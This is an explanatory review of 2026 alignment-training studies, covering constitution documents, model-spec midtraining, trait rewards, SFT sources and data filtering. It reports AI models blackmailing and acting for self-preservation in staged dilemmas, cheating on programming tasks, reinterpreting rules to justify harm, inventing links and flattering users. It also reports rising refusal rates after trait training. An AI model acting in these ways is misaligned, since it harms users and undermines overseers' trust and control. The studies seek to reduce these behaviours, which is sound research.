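To get better responses, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, then deleted them before training. The assistant still made the right decision in every example, but now explained its ethical reasons more often. These explanations were in the visible response, not in hidden reasoning.

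Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. However, the instructions also changed the responses in other ways, such as how far the assistant deferred to people. The 3% comes from the best of several sets of instructions, so it is probably slightly too favourable. Training again on the same responses with the reasons deleted would isolate the effect of the reasons.

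In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so these conversations are much less like the test than the near-copies are. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Training on 3 million tokens of advice still worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model trained on advice did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

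Training a model on near-copies of a test can improve its result on that test without improving its behaviour much elsewhere. Anthropic used such data to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. The model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

Kutasov and colleagues also removed individual steps from the process that produced the advice data. Without the step in which Claude improved the users' questions, the rate of harmful actions was 2%, within the margin of error of the rate for the full process. In the final step, Claude rewrote each response using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude. Without this step, the rate was 19%, little better than with no training.

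Even the unrevised responses came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so the advice format and good intentions were not enough. The rewriting may have improved the reasoning or added more of the constitution's content to the responses. Removing the whole rewriting step can't distinguish between these explanations.

A later experiment used even less data. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 design the post-training for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples brought the checkpoint close to the released model's alignment scores. A dataset this small can teach few new facts, which favours elicitation as the explanation.

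### Whether the gains last through reinforcement learning

Anthropic's models go through reinforcement learning (RL) after these stages, which could undo the improvement. To check, Kutasov and colleagues ran RL on four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model. One version had trained only on ordinary chat and tool-use data. The other three had first trained on documents about the constitution. After that, one trained on ordinary data, one on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, and one on conversations about the model's values.

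The benefits of the documents and the high-quality conversations lasted through RL, and RL improved the models' behaviour further. This was a lenient test, because the RL tasks targeted harmlessness and so reinforced the earlier training. A harder test would use tasks that reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on such tasks.

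The researchers also added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to RL tasks that had been plain conversations. This made the model improve faster on the staged dilemmas, even though the tools were never useful for the user's request.

### Teaching principles through documents

Training on documents about the constitution is a form of synthetic document fine-tuning. Claude wrote texts that resemble blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, all consistent with the constitution. The researchers trained a base model on these texts, and then on a small set of ordinary conversations so that it could act as an assistant.

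They also converted each set of documents into chat data, in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with the document's content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than those trained on chats, and invented fewer claims about it. The gap was much smaller on open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour, but the models trained on documents still did slightly better.

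Kutasov and colleagues suggest that pretraining accustoms a model to learning information from documents, whereas a chat example containing unfamiliar information might teach it that the assistant makes things up on that subject. This resembles the explanation that Gekhman and colleagues proposed for hallucination after fine-tuning on unknown facts, but Anthropic's comparison doesn't test it directly.

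Training on a large set of documents, including many stories about AI systems behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The 65% rate is higher than Sonnet 4's 22% because these models had received only light chat training and the rate covers blackmail alone. Blackmail kept falling as the researchers added documents, up to about 350 million tokens. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations with users.

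### Identical fine-tuning, different values

Information from documents can also determine what a model learns from later examples, because a set of examples usually fits more than one rule. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of an RL agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

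*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used documents to settle this kind of ambiguity. A model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution. In midtraining, the researchers train a base model on documents about its spec before fine-tuning it on conversations.

They tested this with cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained the preferences by affordability, and the other by a liking for American things. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the American spec took more pro-American positions on political questions.

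The fine-tuning was identical, so the difference must come from the documents. Training on the cheese preferences also contributed to the effect, because models trained on the documents and then given only general instruction training showed the intended values less consistently than models also trained on those preferences. The results are averages over four training runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

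A second experiment used a version of the agentic misalignment test on two Qwen models. The fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations in which the assistant followed a spec about self-preservation:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Models first trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning conversations to reach a similar result, depending on the model and on whether the conversations included written reasoning. That count excludes the 41 million tokens of documents, so the reduction in total training data is much smaller. The advantage disappeared when Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned on many conversations with written reasoning, because harmful actions then fell close to zero with or without the documents. These comparisons of dataset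 size used only one training run each.

Li and colleagues then compared three specs with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the reasons for them, and the third added more detailed rules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but they differed more in how often a model reinterpreted its own rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened 20% of the time with the basic rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the reasons. This supports Anthropic's emphasis on reasons, although detailed rules also helped.

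### Are these new facts?

Documents about a constitution add to a model's factual knowledge, and Kutasov and colleagues say they want to teach the constitution as new knowledge. The method therefore does not strictly count as changing behaviour without teaching facts.

These new facts are unusual, however, because they describe how the model should act and why. They do not supply information it needs to understand an executive's emails. A model can also learn them without applying them to itself. After training on the documents, Anthropic's models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

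In one experiment, training on 14 million tokens of openly fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems significantly reduced harmful actions. This is closer to a pure change in behaviour, because such stories can change how a model predicts an AI will act without teaching it that the events happened. The cheese experiment is further from one, because the stated reason for a preference determined which value the model learned.

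Among Anthropic's experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less often. This is weak evidence that recall caused the improvement, because training on more documents would probably improve all three.

Generated documents can also teach false facts by accident. Anthropic therefore told Claude not to include dates, real people, links or any factual detail that did not come from the constitution. Testing the model on unrelated facts before and after training would show whether these precautions worked. The method may still suit a developer who only needs the model's knowledge of the wider world to stay the same, but it is unsuitable if the model must learn no new facts at all.

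### Rewarding good character

OpenAI tried to improve a model's character with rewards instead of documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) data with conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 subject areas, and each had its own marking criteria. A second model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computing, but only on ordinary RL data.

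The model with the trait data did better on 44 of 53 other tests, which covered deception, cheating on programming tasks, health advice and other subjects. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

A model can learn facts from the criteria used to mark its answers. In one example, a user asks about a supposed clinical trial of turmeric for Crohn's disease. The criteria reward the model for withdrawing a claim it cannot verify, but also for distinguishing the evidence on Crohn's disease from that on ulcerative colitis. A model trained with such criteria could therefore improve on medical tests partly by learning medical facts.

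Three further experiments help to rule this out as the main explanation:

- A model trained without any health or science conversations in the trait data still improved on health tests.
- A model whose trait data covered only health did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On a test of cheating on programming tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher means less cheating.
- A model trained on the same conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness, showed no significant improvement on the ten tests examined.

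The last experiment shows that the benefit came from the rewards and not just from seeing the conversations. Together, the three experiments are good evidence of a broad change in behaviour.

Some of that change was greater caution. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on questions both had answered, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals do not explain most of the improvement.

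The model also did better on two tests of other abilities. It scored 76.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 71.5% for the ordinary model, and 30.5% instead of 23.4% on a software engineering test, so the training changed more than character. Better recall, more careful reasoning or information from the science conversations could all have raised the GPQA score, and the study did not track individual facts.

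The trait-trained model was harder to push into bad behaviour. Telling the models to act as a careless medical adviser lowered the ordinary model's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but the trait-trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both responded about equally well to instructions to be a careful adviser. In another experiment, fine-tuning on bad medical advice did less damage to the trait-trained model than to a model that had not yet gone through RL, but ordinary RL might have given the same protection.

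The study's scale is realistic, but many of the tests are internal to OpenAI. On 16 tests based on real user data, the average gain was only 3.6 points. The error bars show uncertainty from the sample of test questions, but not how much the results would differ if the training were repeated.

### Which stage gives Gemini its traits

Rewards for good character can change a model broadly, but RL may not be the main source of a released model's character. Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined this in June 2026, in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning on Gemini's own data, then compared them with the released models.

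The two versions were very similar on most of the safety-related measures. The tests included staged dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that looked harmful, and a programming task on which the model could cheat. The team also graded responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users, but warns that many of the behaviours its automated graders flagged were probably false positives.

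The result shows that pretraining and SFT are enough to produce most of these traits, but it does not rule out a role for RL. If the SFT examples came from an earlier model trained with RL, they could pass on traits that RL had produced. The finding may also depend on what Google's RL rewards, and the team says it may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

### Why filtering the data often fails

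When SFT gives a model an unwanted trait, deleting the examples that show the trait often doesn't fix the problem. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* investigates why. It examines three traits: date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026; blackmail in a staged dilemma; and expressions of negative emotion after a user repeatedly says that an answer is wrong.

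The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, varying only which model wrote the responses. The trained model showed date confusion and blackmail when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not when they were the original OLMo responses, which other models had written. These two traits therefore came mostly from the responses. Negative emotion depended more on the prompts and hardly at all on which model responded to them.

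Next, the researchers looked at the 734 prompts for which a response mentioned a date:

| Responses to those 734 prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Date confusion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | OLMo data | Yes |
| OLMo data | Gemini | No |
| Deleted | Gemini | Yes |
| Deleted | OLMo data | No |

Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and the 540 prompts with a response that involved role-play. A replacement trains the model on a different way to respond, whereas after a deletion the model generalises from its remaining examples, which still come from Gemini.

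The experiment does not show how the remaining examples pass on the trait. They may contain mild versions of it that a filter misses, or the model may infer a whole character from them, including habits that the examples never show. Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. It increased when Gemini's responses were used for just 89 prompts that involved refusals, less than 1% of the data.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found the same difficulty with more ordinary habits when they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples from open data. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible for a habit and trained the model again, but for most habits this worked no better than removing examples at random. Removing 10% of the data did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid, although only about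 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling". Even deleting all the bold formatting from the examples did not reduce how many of the model's answers used bold.

Their methods for finding the examples responsible for a behaviour did work when the behaviour came from a narrow source. In a mixture of risky financial advice and harmless conversations, a language model identified nearly all the bad examples, and removing them cut harmful answers from 18.7% to zero. Filtering also reduced refusal, an exception among the ordinary habits.

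Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the other habits were already present before SFT, as part of an assistant character that almost any assistant data would bring out. Training on programming problems alone produced most of them, which supports this explanation. The model had already seen some assistant-style data late in pretraining. If they are right, SFT mostly elicited these habits, and there was no small set of examples that could be removed to prevent them. However, the programming-only training was much lighter than the full OLMo recipe, and only about half the model's answers were usable as an assistant's replies.

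### Tracing a behaviour to preference pairs

Unwanted behaviour may be easier to trace in preference data, because each pair shows which response training will favour. The interpretability company Goodfire tested this on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. Ai2, which developed Dolci, also publishes the training recipes for its OLMo models, so outsiders can change one part of the process and train again, which they cannot do with Claude or Gemini.

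In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Ai2's SFT data. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally standing for one recognisable concept. To predict what DPO would strengthen, they grouped related features and measured which groups were more active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones.

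After running DPO, they compared the predictions with the actual changes in the model's responses. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation (R² = 0.9) for concepts measured across the whole dataset, and 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. Both the predictions and the outcomes were measured with the same set of features, and the test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the 90% figure does not show that the method can predict behaviour on unfamiliar prompts equally well.

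The analysis found that DPO made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, especially when a user presented them as fiction. This was partly because, in a group of pairs, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. In one pair, the user asks a "rogue AI" in an imaginary world to find a drug dealer.

DPO also made the model add more web links when users asked for resources on sensitive subjects. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that almost all of these links were invented. The model had learned to make answers look well sourced without learning any sources. Training on style can therefore make a model state more falsehoods even if its stored facts stay the same.

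Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to prevent unwanted lessons. One is to remove the responsible examples. Another changes the reward to

r′ = r − λs

where s measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the correction. In the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty, this divides each response's weight by exp(λs/β), which cancels some or all of the incentive to show the concept. They also tried steering the model towards the concept during training, or asking for it in the prompt. In both cases, the model already shows the concept during training, so it has less reason to learn it.

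To test these methods on a behaviour with a known cause, the researchers edited the responses to 5% of the training prompts to mention goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. All four methods greatly reduced these mentions. Removing individual words worked less well for broader traits, such as overconfidence, that are not tied to particular words.

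On the real data, the corrections restored refusals of harmful requests while keeping most of DPO's gains in general ability. They also reduced the overuse of formatting such as bold text and tables, which Rosser and Lee could not do by editing SFT data. One possible reason is that DPO had added the extra formatting through a consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses, whereas SFT had brought out a habit the model already had. The corrections only partly removed the invented links and a tendency to flatter users who asked nonsensical questions about physics.
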